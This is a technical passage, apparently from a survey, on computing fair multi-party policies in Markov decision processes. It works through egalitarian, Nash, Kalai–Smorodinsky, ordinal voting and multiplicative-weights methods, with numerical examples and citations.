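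The usual algorithm solves a series of egalitarian programs. Suppose the only policies are (2, 3, 9), (2, 7, 9) and lotteries over them. The first round gives $v=2$. The algorithm then checks which parties cannot get more than 2 while the others keep at least 2. Only the first party meets this condition, so the algorithm fixes that party's utility at 2 and maximises the minimum of the other two. The second round gives 7 and fixes the second party, and the third gives 9. Each round fixes at least one party, so the algorithm needs at most $n$ rounds. *Equitable Core Imputations for Max-Flow, MST and b-Matching Games* (2024) identifies the parties to fix from the dual of each round's program, which avoids testing every party separately. In the example with A, B and C, the first round fixes A and C at 3.75, which already determines B's utility of 4.25.

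Small numerical errors can prevent this algorithm from finishing. Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023), in *Leximin Approximation*, consider two parties who divide one unit, so the right answer is 0.5 each. If the solver returns 0.49, either party could still get 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49, so neither counts as stuck and the algorithm may never stop. Hartman and colleagues recommend an older method by Ogryczak and Śliwiński, which always stops. They prove that if each program is accurate to within 10%, the final policy is about 89% accurate by their definition of approximate leximin, however many parties there are. This means that no other policy can raise the utility at any place in the ranking from worst-off to best-off by more than about 12% without lowering it at a worse-off place. For linear programs, the errors are easier to control. *Lexicographic Optimization* (2024) proves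 that when the possible utility vectors form a convex polytope, as they do here, a small enough solver tolerance brings the result as close to leximin as desired.

A single weighted sum could in principle replace the rounds by giving the worst-off party a huge weight, the next a smaller one, and so on. Chen and Hooker note that suitable weights exist but vary so much in size that the computation becomes unstable.

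Chen and Hooker's more basic concern is how much the other parties lose. Leximin ranks (2.01, 2.01, 2.01) above (2, 7, 9), although the first party gains only 0.01 and the others lose 11.98 between them. In the example with A, B and C, the egalitarian policy raises C's utility from 0 to 3.75 and reduces the total from 18 to 11.75. They favour giving priority only to parties whose utility is within a chosen distance of the lowest. Their method requires some variables to be whole numbers, which generally makes the programs harder to solve.

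### If utilities are not comparable

Both rules need a common scale to compare the parties' utilities, and it is hard to see where one would come from. Alamdari and colleagues point out that it can't be inferred from the parties' behaviour, because a party whose rewards were doubled would choose the same policies. Scaling each party's utility to its own range imposes a common unit, but doesn't show that getting its own best policy matters as much to A as to C.

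Alamdari and colleagues respond by using only each party's ranking of the policies, as in an election. Because there are infinitely many policies, they measure volume instead of counting policies. The flow constraints define a polytope whose points are occupancy measures, and a policy's score with a party is the fraction of the polytope's volume that the party likes no better than that policy. These scores don't depend on the zero point or unit of any party's utility.

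Their *max-quantile* rule selects the policy whose lowest score is highest. In the example, the polytope is the line from $q=0$ to $q=1$. A and B give a policy the score $q$ and C gives it $1-q$, so the rule selects $q=0.5$, with utilities (5, 5, 3). Selecting the policy with the highest total score instead gives a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points according to rank. The total is $1+q$, so Borda selects X.

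Some policy always scores at least $1/e$, or about 37%, with every party, no matter how many parties there are or how much they disagree. Finding the max-quantile policy takes more computation than finding the egalitarian one. Planners choose a trial score, estimate the utility at which each party reaches that score, and use a linear program to check whether any policy gives every party at least its required utility. They raise or lower the trial score until they find the highest one that works. The linear programs take little compute, but finding each party's thresholds requires repeated estimates of a volume with up to $|S|\times|A|$ dimensions. The number of estimates per threshold grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, and a known randomised algorithm approximates each volume in polynomial time.

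Other voting rules are harder to compute. Under approval voting, each party approves the policies that exceed a chosen score, and the policy with the most approvals wins. If the required score is above 7/8, finding the winner is NP-hard, so no algorithm is likely to solve every case in polynomial time. Alamdari and colleagues use mixed-integer programs for approval voting and the Borda count, but do not settle the computational complexity of Borda.

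In their tests with five warehouses and ten parties, they estimated the scores from 500,000 random policies. This took up to two hours per case on 20 parallel processes. Each voting rule then took less than ten minutes. They say going beyond thousands of parties, states and actions will require better algorithms.

The max-quantile policies were much more equal than the others, with a Gini index of 0.06 (0 is perfect equality) against 0.20 for the utilitarian policies and 0.21 for the egalitarian ones. But the comparison favours the ordinal rules, because Alamdari and colleagues gave the parties randomly chosen scales, applied the utilitarian and egalitarian rules to the unscaled utilities, and then measured equality after scaling each party's utilities to that party's own range. They didn't test either rule on scaled utilities, which would have required at most 20 extra planner calls.

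Measuring by volume also makes the outcome depend on how the modellers describe the world. Suppose they list action Y twice under different names. The available options are the same, but the polytope becomes a triangle with more of its volume close to Y. C's score for a policy falls from $1-q$ to $(1-q)^2$, while A's and B's rises from $q$ to $1-(1-q)^2$. The max-quantile rule therefore selects $q=0.293$ instead of $q=0.5$, which reduces A's utility from 5 to 2.93 and raises C's from 3 to 4.24. The utilitarian and egalitarian policies do not change, because a duplicate action adds no new utility vectors.

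## The Nash policy as a convex program

The Nash rule doesn't need a common unit for the parties' utilities either. It depends only on which utility vectors are available, so listing action Y twice changes nothing. However, the product of gains isn't linear in the occupancy measure, so planners can't maximise it with a linear program. They can instead use a convex program, which maximises a concave function over a convex set and is almost as easy to solve as a linear one.

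### From a product to a sum of logarithms

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger number always has a larger logarithm. The policy with the largest product of gains is therefore also the one that solves

$$\max_x\;\sum_i\log\Big(\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)-d_i\Big),$$

together with the flow constraints. Mandal and Gan use this program with every $d_i$ equal to zero.

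The logarithms matter because the product of the gains isn't concave. For a concave function, the value halfway between two points is at least the average of the values at those points. If two parties' gains both rise from 1 to 3, their product rises from 1 to 9, an average of 5, but it is 4 at the halfway point, where both gains are 2. The sum of the logarithms is 1.39 at the halfway point, which is above its average of 1.10. Each party's gain is linear in the occupancy measure, so its logarithm is concave, and so is the sum of the logarithms. A solver therefore can't stop at a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Hall and colleagues use the geometric mean of the gains, which is also concave and selects the same policy.

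Concavity fails if the unknowns are the policy's action probabilities. Take the project with two checkpoints again, but suppose one party gets 1 if the system completes the project and another gets 1 if it stops. The Nash policy completes the project with probability 1/2, for a product of 1/4. The system can do this by continuing with probability 1/2 at the first checkpoint and with certainty at the second, or the other way round. Averaging the action probabilities of these two optimal policies gives a 3/4 probability of continuing at each checkpoint. The system then completes the project with probability 9/16, and the product falls to 0.246. Averaging the occupancy measures instead keeps the probability of completion at 1/2.

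The optimal utility vector is unique, since a lottery between two different vectors with the same product would have a larger product. The optimal occupancy measure is not always unique, although Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) claim in *FairDICE* that it is. If two actions have the same rewards and the same effects, the system can divide its choices between them in any way without changing the utility vector.

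### The example step by step

With the disagreement point at zero, the sum to maximise is

$$\log(10q)+\log(2+6q)+\log(6-6q).$$

At $q=0$ A gains nothing and at $q=1$ C gains nothing, so the best $q$ lies in between, where the derivative is zero:

$$\frac{1}{q}+\frac{3}{1+3q}-\frac{1}{1-q}=0.$$

Multiplying by $q(1+3q)(1-q)$ gives

$$1+4q-9q^2=0.$$

The only positive solution is $q=(2+\sqrt{13})/9$, or about 0.623, and the utilities are about (6.23, 5.74, 2.26).

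The derivative can also be read in terms of percentage changes in utility. Raising $q$ by 0.01 from this point would raise A's utility by about 1.6% and B's by about 1.0%, and lower C's by about 2.7%. These changes cancel out (apart from rounding), so engineers also call the rule *proportional fairness*. Chen and Hooker mention that it is common in bandwidth allocation and traffic signal timing.

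The same condition holds for any number of parties. If $u_i^*$ is party $i$'s utility under the Nash policy, then for every policy $\pi$

$$\sum_i\frac{u_i(\pi)-d_i}{u_i^*-d_i}\;\le\;n.$$

Mandal and Gan derive this with $d=0$ as a step in a proof, but it is also a convenient way to check the solver's answer, which takes a single planner call with each party's reward weighted by one over its gain. If no policy scores higher than the Nash policy under these weights, the answer is right. In the example, X and Y both give a sum of exactly 3.

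The check also implies a minimum utility for each party. If utilities are never negative and the disagreement point is zero, no single term can exceed $n$, so every party gets at least $1/n$ of its ideal utility. For A, B and C, the minimums are 3.33, 2.67 and 2, so C's utility of 2.26 is not far above its minimum.

In this form, changing a party's unit only adds a constant to the sum, such as $\log 10$ for C's smaller unit. A constant added to both a party's utility and its disagreement utility cancels inside the logarithm.

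The number of parties does matter. If D and E join with the same utilities as C, the term $\log(6-6q)$ counts three times, and the condition becomes $1+2q-15q^2=0$. This gives $q=1/3$, with 3.33 for A and 4 for everyone else. A gets less than the 3.75 it would get under the egalitarian rule, whose result doesn't change when copies are added. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (Vazirani, 2009) cites a general result by Ehud Kalai that raising one party's gain to the power $w$ has the same effect as including $w$ copies of that party. Designers can therefore give a larger exponent to a party that represents many people.

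### Why the program needs a disagreement point

Hall and colleagues explain why a rule that doesn't compare utilities between parties needs a fixed reference point. If the zero and unit of each party's utility scale are arbitrary and there are at least three outcomes, the only rules that satisfy the Pareto principle, continuity and independence of irrelevant alternatives are dictatorships, in which one party's utility decides everything. Allowing the rule to also depend on a benchmark outcome that is worse for everyone than all the others makes the Nash rule possible. It is then the only rule that meets these conditions and counts all parties equally.

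Engineering systems often have a natural benchmark, such as a fallback policy or minimal service. Hall and colleagues discuss a grid operator that must limit how much solar power each household feeds into the grid. The operator doesn't know how much the income from exported power matters to each household. But if the benchmark is zero exports and each household's gain is proportional to the power it exports, the operator only has to measure exports. The unknown proportionality factor for each household only adds a constant to the logarithm of its gain.

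Chen and Hooker, however, argue that this property, invariance to each party's units, may rule out the comparisons people need to judge fairness. They also point out that rational bargaining from an unfair disagreement point can lead to an unfair outcome. The solver can't correct for this because it takes the disagreement point as given.

### Finding a policy that benefits everyone

The logarithm of zero or a negative number is undefined, so the program only works if some policy gives every party a positive gain. Suppose a fourth party gets nothing from X, Y or disagreement. The product is then zero for every $q$, so all lotteries tie under the rule. Many points may satisfy all the constraints, but the objective is undefined at every one of them. Vazirani (2010), in *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game*, notes that this kind of failure doesn't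 occur in linear programming.

Planners can test whether all parties can gain at once by applying the egalitarian program to gains over the disagreement point. The program finds the largest gain $t$ that it can guarantee every party, and the test passes exactly when $t$ is positive. The resulting policy is also a suitable starting point for the Nash program. In the example, the test gives $q=0.375$ and $t=3.75$. Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces the objective with a parabola and moves to its maximum, then takes $q$ from 0.375 to 0.587, 0.624 and 0.623.

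If the best $t$ is zero or negative, the multipliers from the same linear program prove that the parties can't all gain. For instance, if A, B and C could get (6, 5, 3) without an agreement, the multipliers would be (0.375, 0, 0.625), the same weights that earlier showed this target to be unachievable. Every policy would then leave A or C worse off.

Even when some policies leave nobody worse off, certain parties may not gain under any of them. Planners can identify these parties by solving one linear program for each party, which maximises its utility while keeping everyone at or above the disagreement point. They then leave the parties who can't gain out of the product, but keep the constraints that protect them. The remaining parties can all gain together, because a lottery over the policies these programs found benefits each of them.

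A gradient method can fail even from a good starting point. Vazirani describes how 3G base stations divided connection time among users by maximising the sum of the logarithms of their utilities. Qualcomm had built a gradient method for this into its chips. Some users got unacceptably little, so engineers let users set a minimum $c_i$ and changed the terms to $\log(v_i-c_i)$, where $v_i$ is user $i$'s utility. The gradient divides by $v_i-c_i$, which could be tiny or negative during the computation, and the method became unstable. Researchers at Lucent kept the original objective and imposed the minimums as constraints. Vazirani considers it unclear whether the result was fair, and it was still hard to determine whether the system could meet all the minimums at once.

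### What each party adds to the computation

Interior-point methods avoid this instability by keeping every gain positive throughout. They add a *barrier* to the objective, a penalty that grows without limit near the edge of the feasible set, and gradually weaken it. *Convex Optimization* (2014) gives their total cost as roughly

$$M\sqrt{\nu}\,\log\frac{\nu}{\varepsilon},$$

where $M$ is the cost of one Newton step, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $\nu$ measures the complexity of the barrier. According to *Lectures on optimization* (2026), each linear inequality adds 1 to $\nu$. *On the Estimation of Multinomial Logit and Nested Logit Models* (2025) shows that each logarithmic term adds a constant, which is usually 3.

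For the model with five warehouses, $\nu$ is therefore about $1{,}458+3n$. Going from ten parties to a thousand raises $\sqrt{\nu}$ from 39 to 67, so the solver needs at most about 1.7 times as many iterations (ignoring the logarithm). Each iteration also takes longer, because every party adds a term to the matrix the solver inverts. The solver's work still grows far more slowly than the grid of weights, which already had 92,378 points for ten parties.

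Each additional correct digit takes about the same number of iterations because the error appears only inside a logarithm. Simpler methods don't have this advantage. *Time-Efficient Algorithms for Nash-Bargaining-Based Matching Market Models* (2021) analyses one that solves a weighted-sum problem and adjusts the weights at each step. The paper's bound on iterations is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, so one more correct digit may take ten times as many.

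### The link to market equilibrium

Kim and colleagues describe the Nash program for policies as a sequential version of a convex program that Eisenberg and Gale published in 1959. The 1959 program models a market in which buyers with fixed budgets divide a fixed supply of goods. If buyer $i$ has a budget $m_i$ and a utility $v_i$ that is linear in the goods it receives, the program maximises $\sum_i m_i\log v_i$ subject to the supply of each good. The solution is a market equilibrium, and the multipliers on the supply constraints are its prices. In the Nash program for policies, flow constraints replace the supply constraints.

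A and B both benefit when the system runs X, whereas in an ordinary market only one buyer can use a given unit of a good. The prices therefore have to differ between the parties. Suppose each party has a budget of 1, and its price for running a policy with certainty is its utility under that policy divided by its Nash utility. Running X would then cost A 1.61 and B 1.39, and running Y would cost B 0.35 and C 2.65. The prices for each policy add up to 3, and at $q=0.623$ each party spends exactly its budget.

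In theory, the market program is also no harder to solve than a linear one. *A Path to the Arrow-Debreu Competitive Market Equilibrium* (Ye, 2004) gives an interior-point method for $n$ players with a running time of order $n^4\log(1/\varepsilon)$, in line with the best bound for linear programs of the same size. Not every fair division method scales this well. *Nash-Bargaining-Based Models for Matching Markets* (2021) compares Nash bargaining with an older pricing mechanism for matching people to items. The only known way to search exhaustively for that mechanism's equilibrium is practical for at most ten participants.

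Vazirani shows that a series of linear programs can solve two-party problems with linear constraints exactly, without a convex solver. The answer is always rational if the inputs are. If the system served only A and C, $q$ would be 1/2. With three parties the answer may be irrational, as $(2+\sqrt{13})/9$ is, so a solver that works with fractions can only approximate it. Some larger problems do have exact algorithms. Vazirani gives one for traders who bargain over how to redistribute their goods, but it relies on the structure of that market.

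### Axioms for policies

Mandal and Gan set out four axioms for scoring policies:

- A policy that is better for some parties and worse for none must score higher.
- Renaming the parties must not change the score.
- If one policy scores between two others, some mixture of those two, taken over occupancy measures, must score the same as it does.
- The ranking of two policies may depend only on the ratio of each party's utilities under them.

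If at least four actions are available in every state, any score that satisfies all four axioms ranks policies the same way as the product of utilities. The minimum fails the first axiom, because gains to anyone but the worst-off don't change it, and it fails the condition on ratios.

The condition on ratios, that only percentage changes matter, already rules out the sum and the minimum. The result also requires positive utilities, although Mandal and Gan state it more broadly. When utilities can be zero, the product violates the first axiom because it is zero for both (0, 1) and (0, 2). Mandal and Gan also set the disagreement point to zero, so a planner with a different one has to apply the axioms to gains over that point.

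They also show that the Nash policy gives every party at least $1/n$ of what the egalitarian policy would, and that no better general guarantee is possible. In their worst case, one action gives every party a small utility $\delta$, while the other gives 1 to everyone except the first party, which gets almost nothing. The Nash policy takes the second action most of the time, so the first party gets only about $\delta/n$. In the example, C does better than the guarantee, getting 2.26 under the Nash policy compared with 3.75 under the egalitarian policy.

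### Learning the Nash policy

So far, the planner has known the world model. Mandal and Gan also study a system that must learn the transition probabilities over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Before every episode, it plans with the most favourable model consistent with its observations. Its *regret* is how far its policies fall short of the best one in total, measured in the rule's own objective. The bounds below are for $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1. They omit constants, and the upper bounds also omit logarithmic factors.

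| Rule | Regret at most | Regret at least, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | $nH^{n+1}S\sqrt{AT}$ | $n(H/2)^n\sqrt{SAT}$ |
| Egalitarian | $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ |

The Nash bounds grow exponentially with the number of parties $n$, while the egalitarian bounds don't depend on $n$. The exponential growth partly reflects the scale of the objective, since a product of $n$ utilities can be as large as $H^n$. In Mandal and Gan's worst case, all parties have the same rewards, so learning is no harder than for one party. The best product in that case is about $(H/2)^n$, and the regret relative to it grows only linearly with $n$.

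The upper bound is a bigger concern. If the best policy gives each of 20 parties half of $H$, its product is about a millionth of $H^{20}$, and the guarantee means little until the system has run for an enormous number of episodes. The two bounds leave open whether learning has to take that long.

Kim and colleagues' 2025 algorithm, FairDICE, is for systems that can't experiment and have to learn from a fixed set of recorded data. It adds only one number per party to an existing single-reward method. These numbers act as weights, and at the Nash policy each would equal one over the party's utility. FairDICE also penalises policies that differ greatly from the recorded behaviour. With this penalty, the weights determine a single policy, whereas without it they leave X and Y tied in the three-party example. But the penalty also moves the result away from the exact Nash policy.

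In a small test, an agent moved through four rooms with three goals, each rewarding a different objective. The data came from 300 random runs. The utilitarian version of the algorithm favoured the nearest goal and reached a total return of 0.086, with a score of 0.50 on an equality index whose maximum is 1. The Nash version had an equality score of 0.996 and a total return of 0.082, only about 5% lower.

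## The Kalai–Smorodinsky policy: one solve per party and one more

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule doesn't depend on the parties' units either, and planners can apply it using only linear programs. But it compares each party's gain with the most that party could gain, so planners have to find the ideal point first.

### The procedure

Planners first make one call per party to find the best utilities $m_i$, as they do when they scale each party's utility to its own range. They then solve the egalitarian program with one change: each party must reach at least a fraction $t$ of its own possible gain, rather than a common level of utility. The constraint for each party becomes

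$$\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)-d_i\;\ge\;t\,(m_i-d_i),$$

and the program makes $t$ as large as possible. It has exactly as many variables and constraints as the egalitarian one.

The planner calls are independent, so they can run in parallel. With 20 parties, this method takes 20 calls and one linear program, 21 solves in total, while the grid of weights in steps of 0.1 needed 20 million calls. Mapping the frontier often includes the same calls, as it did in the three-party example.

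Planners can also search for the common fraction $t$ directly. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), which applies the rule to limits on household electricity generation, points out that $t$ is the only parameter left to optimise. The first achievability query can test whether some policy gives every party half its possible gain. If such a policy exists, the next query tests a higher fraction, and if not, a lower one. Ten queries narrow $t$ to within 0.001.

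For A, B and C the ideal point is (10, 8, 6) and the disagreement point is zero, so the inequalities are

$$10q\ge 10t,\qquad 2+6q\ge 8t,\qquad 6-6q\ge 6t.$$

The first inequality gives $t\le q$ and the last gives $t\le 1-q$, so $t$ can't exceed 0.5. At $q=0.5$ the utilities are (5, 5, 3), and B's inequality holds strictly. If D and E join with the same utilities as C, their inequalities are identical to C's, so the policy stays the same.

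Dividing by the possible gain can make a large difference. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) uses the rule to choose one statistical model for several groups of people. In data from North Dakota, age predicts income about ten times better for non-white workers than for white workers. Minimising the largest shortfall from each group's best model, without dividing, gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and left white workers worse off than with no model. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gave both groups 57%. The rule can't leave anyone below the disagreement point if the fallback is an available option, because $t=0$ is then possible.

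### Three or more parties

In the example, B gets 62.5% of its possible gain, while A and C get 50%. Equalizing the fractions would give (5, 4, 3), which is worse for B and no better for A or C. With two parties, some point on the frontier always gives equal fractions, because the first party's fraction falls from 1 and the second's rises to 1 along the frontier from the first party's best policy to the second's. With three parties, the frontier does not always cross the line from the disagreement point to the ideal point.

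*Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives an example in which equalizing the parties' fractions wastes more. The efficient policies are lotteries over (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so the first party can always have 1, but equal fractions would give everyone 0.5.

Roth (1979), in *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games*, proved that no efficient rule keeps all the other properties that define the two-party rule. Efficiency conflicts with monotonicity, which requires that new options not hurt anyone if every party's best possible outcome stays the same. Add a policy with utilities (0, 1, 1) to the two in Goel and Krishnaswamy's example. Each party's best outcome is still 1, but every lottery over the three policies gives a total of 2, so some party must get less than 1. Without the policy that gives this party 0, both remaining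 policies would give it 1, so adding that policy hurts it. Roth also assumed that the rule treats the parties symmetrically, but this argument doesn't need that assumption, and *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* (2015) proves the result without it.

Designers can keep monotonicity if they accept a weaker kind of efficiency, which requires only that no other policy makes *everyone* better off. The point (5, 4, 3) meets this requirement. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* uses this weaker efficiency to characterise the rule for any number of parties, provided that parties can always discard utility.

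The alternative is Haruo Imai's 1983 extension, which applies leximin to the fractions. It is fully efficient, but its monotonicity condition is weaker. As Han and colleagues explain, the condition protects a party from new options only if those options don't change the combinations of utilities available to the *other* parties. The policy (0, 1, 1) lets the second and third parties both have 1, which was impossible before, so the condition doesn't protect the first party. Imai's version is probably the better choice for policies, since few parties would agree to discard utility to satisfy an axiom. Han and colleagues leave open how to compute it efficiently for their statistical models, but for occupancy measures it takes at most $n$ linear programs.

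### When a planner call falls short

A planner that stops early or gets stuck underestimates a party's best utility. Suppose it finds only 4 for C instead of 6. C's inequality becomes $6-6q\ge 4t$, and the program returns $q=0.6$ and utilities (6, 5.6, 2.4). The poor solve lowers C's utility by a fifth and raises A's by 1. The error isn't visible in the output, because C appears to get 60% of its possible gain when it really gets 40%.

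If every call finds at least 90% of the party's possible gain, every party still gets at least 90% of the fraction that the exact program would have guaranteed, because lower targets can only raise $t$ and each target is at most 10% too low. The errors cancel if all the calls fall short by the same percentage, but they can disadvantage a party if planning is harder for it than for the rest, for instance because its rewards are rare or arrive late. Giving each party equal computing time therefore doesn't ensure equal treatment.

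To know how good a call is, planners need an upper bound as well as the policy it found. Any table of state values $V$ that satisfies

$$V(s)\;\ge\;r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\qquad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

gives one, because party $i$ can't get more than $\sum_s\mu(s)V(s)$ under any policy. If C's best utility lies somewhere between 4 and 6, C's 2.4 is between 40% and 60% of it, and the parties can see that the planner should keep working. Keeping C within 1% of its correct utility in the example requires a value of at least 5.88, which is 2% below the true one.

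Parties with little to gain need the most accurate values. If C could get 5.9 by walking away, its possible gain would be 0.1, and an error of 0.05 would halve it. For models fitted to limited data, Han and colleagues prove that the loss in the guaranteed fraction is at most proportional to the estimation error divided by the possible gain of the group with the least to gain.

Values that are too high also cause harm. Suppose C's best policy is worth 9 but has no safety proof. If planners use 9 in the program, $q$ falls to 0.4 and C gets 3.6, so C gains from a policy that the gatekeeper would never allow. All $n+1$ solves should therefore include the safety limits. The single-party policies don't need proofs if they are used only as benchmarks.

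As with scaled utilities, a safe but far-fetched policy can still change the result. Policy Z, which is worth 50 to A alone, would move the utilities to about (19.2, 3.1, 2.3).

### Where the disagreement point comes from

Engineers who use the rule to balance several objectives often have no natural disagreement point. Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, describe the usual substitute, the *nadir point*, which lists each objective's worst value among the efficient solutions. The nadir point is hard to compute with three or more objectives. An estimate that needs less computation takes each objective's worst value among the single-objective optima, which are already known from finding the ideal point, but it can be too high or too low. In the example, both methods give (0, 2, 0), and the policy is again $q=0.5$. All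 three fractions are now exactly one half, because B's gain is measured from 2.

The parties can instead state the minimum utility they would accept. If C states a minimum of 2, its utility rises from 3 to 3.6, so parties have a reason to exaggerate their minimums.

Such limits also raise the question of which policies should count toward the ideal point. Goel and Krishnaswamy count only those that leave nobody below the disagreement point. A's best utility is then 6.67 instead of 10, because C must keep at least 2. The resulting Kalai–Smorodinsky policy gives C a utility of 4. Under this definition, the first $n$ solves are linear programs with minimum utilities for the other parties, and ordinary planner calls can't enforce those minimums.

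### When every evaluation is expensive

Sometimes the only way to learn how good a design is for each party is to run a slow simulation. *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (Binois, Picheny and colleagues, 2019) studies this situation, with each objective as a party. There is no linear program to solve, the results may be noisy, and only a hundred or so evaluations may be possible, which is far too few to trace a frontier in eight or nine dimensions.

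Their method fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to each objective. The model predicts the results of untested designs and how uncertain each prediction is. A simple way to use it is to cycle through $2p+1$ searches for $p$ objectives: $p$ for the ideal point, $p$ for the nadir point and one for the compromise. But this spends the same effort on every search, however much is left to learn from it. Binois and colleagues' main algorithm chooses each evaluation as follows:

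1. It draws many versions of the objectives that are consistent with the results so far.
2. It finds the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution of each version and measures how widely these solutions are spread.
3. It evaluates the design that it expects to reduce this spread the most, and updates the models.

An evaluation may improve the estimate of the ideal point, the nadir point or the nearby frontier, depending on which matters most at that stage. The method was tested on four problems.

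| Problem | Objectives | Settings to choose | Initial + chosen evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test function | 4 | 5 | 10 + 60 |
| Six variants of another test function | 6 | 6 | 12 + 78 |
| Neural network that reads handwritten digits | 8 | 6 | 50 + 50 |
| Simulator of a building's occupants | 9 | 13 | 100 + 100 |

Binois and colleagues could compute the right answer for the two test functions and use it for comparison. Their algorithm came much closer to it than the simple cycle did, and a few runs found it exactly. A method designed to map the frontier did worse than random sampling on the four-objective problem because it didn't search for central compromises. When the team optimised only two of the second function's six objectives, the other four lost more on average than those two gained, so leaving parties out is a poor way to save computation.

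The two realistic problems have no known answer, and the results on them are mixed. In the neural network problem, each evaluation took up to 30 minutes, and the smallest fraction improved by only about 1%. The nadir point was so bad on every objective that almost any reasonable network looked close to ideal. In the other problem, an occupant simulator had to match nine measurements, such as heating energy and hours of sleep, and the algorithm improved substantially on the initial designs. The nadir point seemed hardest to learn, and the uncertainty was smallest when users set their own limits on some of the errors. Only 55 of the 400 designs evaluated across all runs on this problem were dominated, so Pareto efficiency alone ruled out few of them.

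Binois and colleagues also tried a version that replaces each objective's value with its rank among all possible designs, much like the max-quantile rule. Rescaling any single objective doesn't change the result, but the result does depend on how the modellers describe the settings.

### One party that holds back the rest

Suppose a lottery is unacceptable and the system must run either X or Y. X gives A 10, B 8 and C nothing, while Y gives C 6 and A nothing, so the largest fraction that every party can get is zero. Chen and Hooker object that in such cases the rule, in its strict equal-fraction form, leaves everyone at the disagreement point. Here that point is (0, 0, 0), even though X would make A and B better off without making C worse off.

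If a lottery over policies is acceptable, it solves the problem. When no party's best policy puts anyone else below the disagreement point, choosing among the $n$ parties' best policies with equal probability gives every party at least $1/n$ of its possible gain. The rule therefore guarantees each of three parties at least a third of its possible gain, and it achieves half in the example.

The guarantee can fail if one party's best policy harms another. For example, three policies might give three parties gains of (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first two parties' gains add up to zero, so the common fraction is zero, and the program may leave the third party with no gain. Goel and Krishnaswamy's definition of the ideal point avoids this. Neither of the first two parties can gain without harming the other, so their possible gain is zero and their inequalities only require that neither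 loses. The program then selects the third policy.

Without lotteries, Imai's extension ranks X above Y. Both give some party nothing, but the next-smallest fraction is 1 under X and 0.25 under Y. C still gets nothing, but A and B no longer have to get nothing too.

Chen and Hooker say the other welfare rules they review don't have this problem. For the Nash rule that is only half true, since X, Y and disagreement all tie at a product of zero. Another family they discuss, *α-fairness*, maximises

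$$\sum_i\frac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}.$$

This rule is utilitarian at $\alpha=0$, becomes the Nash rule (with zero as the disagreement point) as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and approaches the egalitarian rule when $\alpha$ is very large. At $\alpha=0.5$ it selects X, which scores 12.0 against 7.7 for Y. If lotteries are allowed, it selects $q\approx 0.82$.

The parameter also addresses Chen and Hooker's broader complaint that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can take a great deal from the other parties to benefit one that is hard to help, with no way to adjust how much. Raising C from 0 to 3 takes a total of 8 from A and B, whereas at $\alpha=0.5$ C gets about 1.1 and A and B give up about 2.9. But someone has to choose $\alpha$, a choice Chen and Hooker find hard to justify in practice, and for any value other than 1 the result again depends on the parties' units.

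## Large world models and very many parties

With twenty warehouses, the linear program has 73 billion variables, too many to write down. A planner for a single reward function may still work, because it can use a simulator and consider only the states it reaches. The utilitarian policy then takes one call to this planner, as before. The egalitarian and Nash policies take a series of calls with changing party weights, and the answer is a lottery over the policies those calls return.

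### Multiplicative weights for the egalitarian policy

Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, treat the problem as a repeated game between a planner and an adversary who decides which parties count most. In terms of policies and parties, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Every party starts with the same weight.
2. The planner finds the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards.
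3. The algorithm evaluates this policy for every party and cuts each party's weight by a factor that grows with the utility it received. Badly served parties therefore gain weight relative to the others.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for $T$ rounds. The result is a lottery that gives each of the $T$ policies a probability of $1/T$.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, use the same method in Markov decision processes, but to learn from an expert whose reward function is unknown. They assume the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features and plan for the worst possible weights. If each feature is one party's reward and there is no expert, the worst weights put all the weight on the worst-off party, so the algorithm finds the egalitarian policy.

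Suppose that in the three-party example, a party's weight halves for every 5 units of utility it receives. The first three rounds are:

| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Score of X | Score of Y | Planner returns | Average utilities so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 6.00 | 2.67 | X | (10, 8, 0) |
| 2 | 0.16, 0.21, 0.63 | 3.25 | 4.22 | Y | (5, 5, 3) |
| 3 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.47 | 4.81 | 3.33 | X | (6.67, 6, 2) |

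After ten rounds, the planner has returned X four times and Y six times. The lottery gives (4, 4.4, 3.6), while the exact egalitarian policy guarantees everyone 3.75. Each round also gives an upper limit on the best guarantee, because the lowest utility can't exceed a weighted average of all of them. The tightest limit so far is 3.96, so the parties would know that the best guarantee lies between 3.6 and 3.96 without solving the linear program.

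For utilities between 0 and 1 and a suitable step size, Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-off party's utility is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{T}}$$

below the best possible. An error of 0.05 therefore takes at most 1,843 calls for ten parties and 11,053 for a million. The growth is logarithmic because weights change exponentially. A party that starts with one millionth of the total weight needs only about twice as many rounds to dominate as one that starts with a thousandth. Accuracy costs more, since halving the error takes four times as many calls.

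The planner can be approximate. If every call reaches at least 90% of the best weighted score, the worst-off party gets at least 90% of the best guarantee, minus the same error term. Syed and Schapire also allow for errors in evaluating the policies. Their bound counts these errors twice and planning errors once. It also includes the discount factor $\gamma$ explicitly. For a fixed error in unscaled utilities, the number of calls grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, because utilities can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$ when rewards are at most 1.

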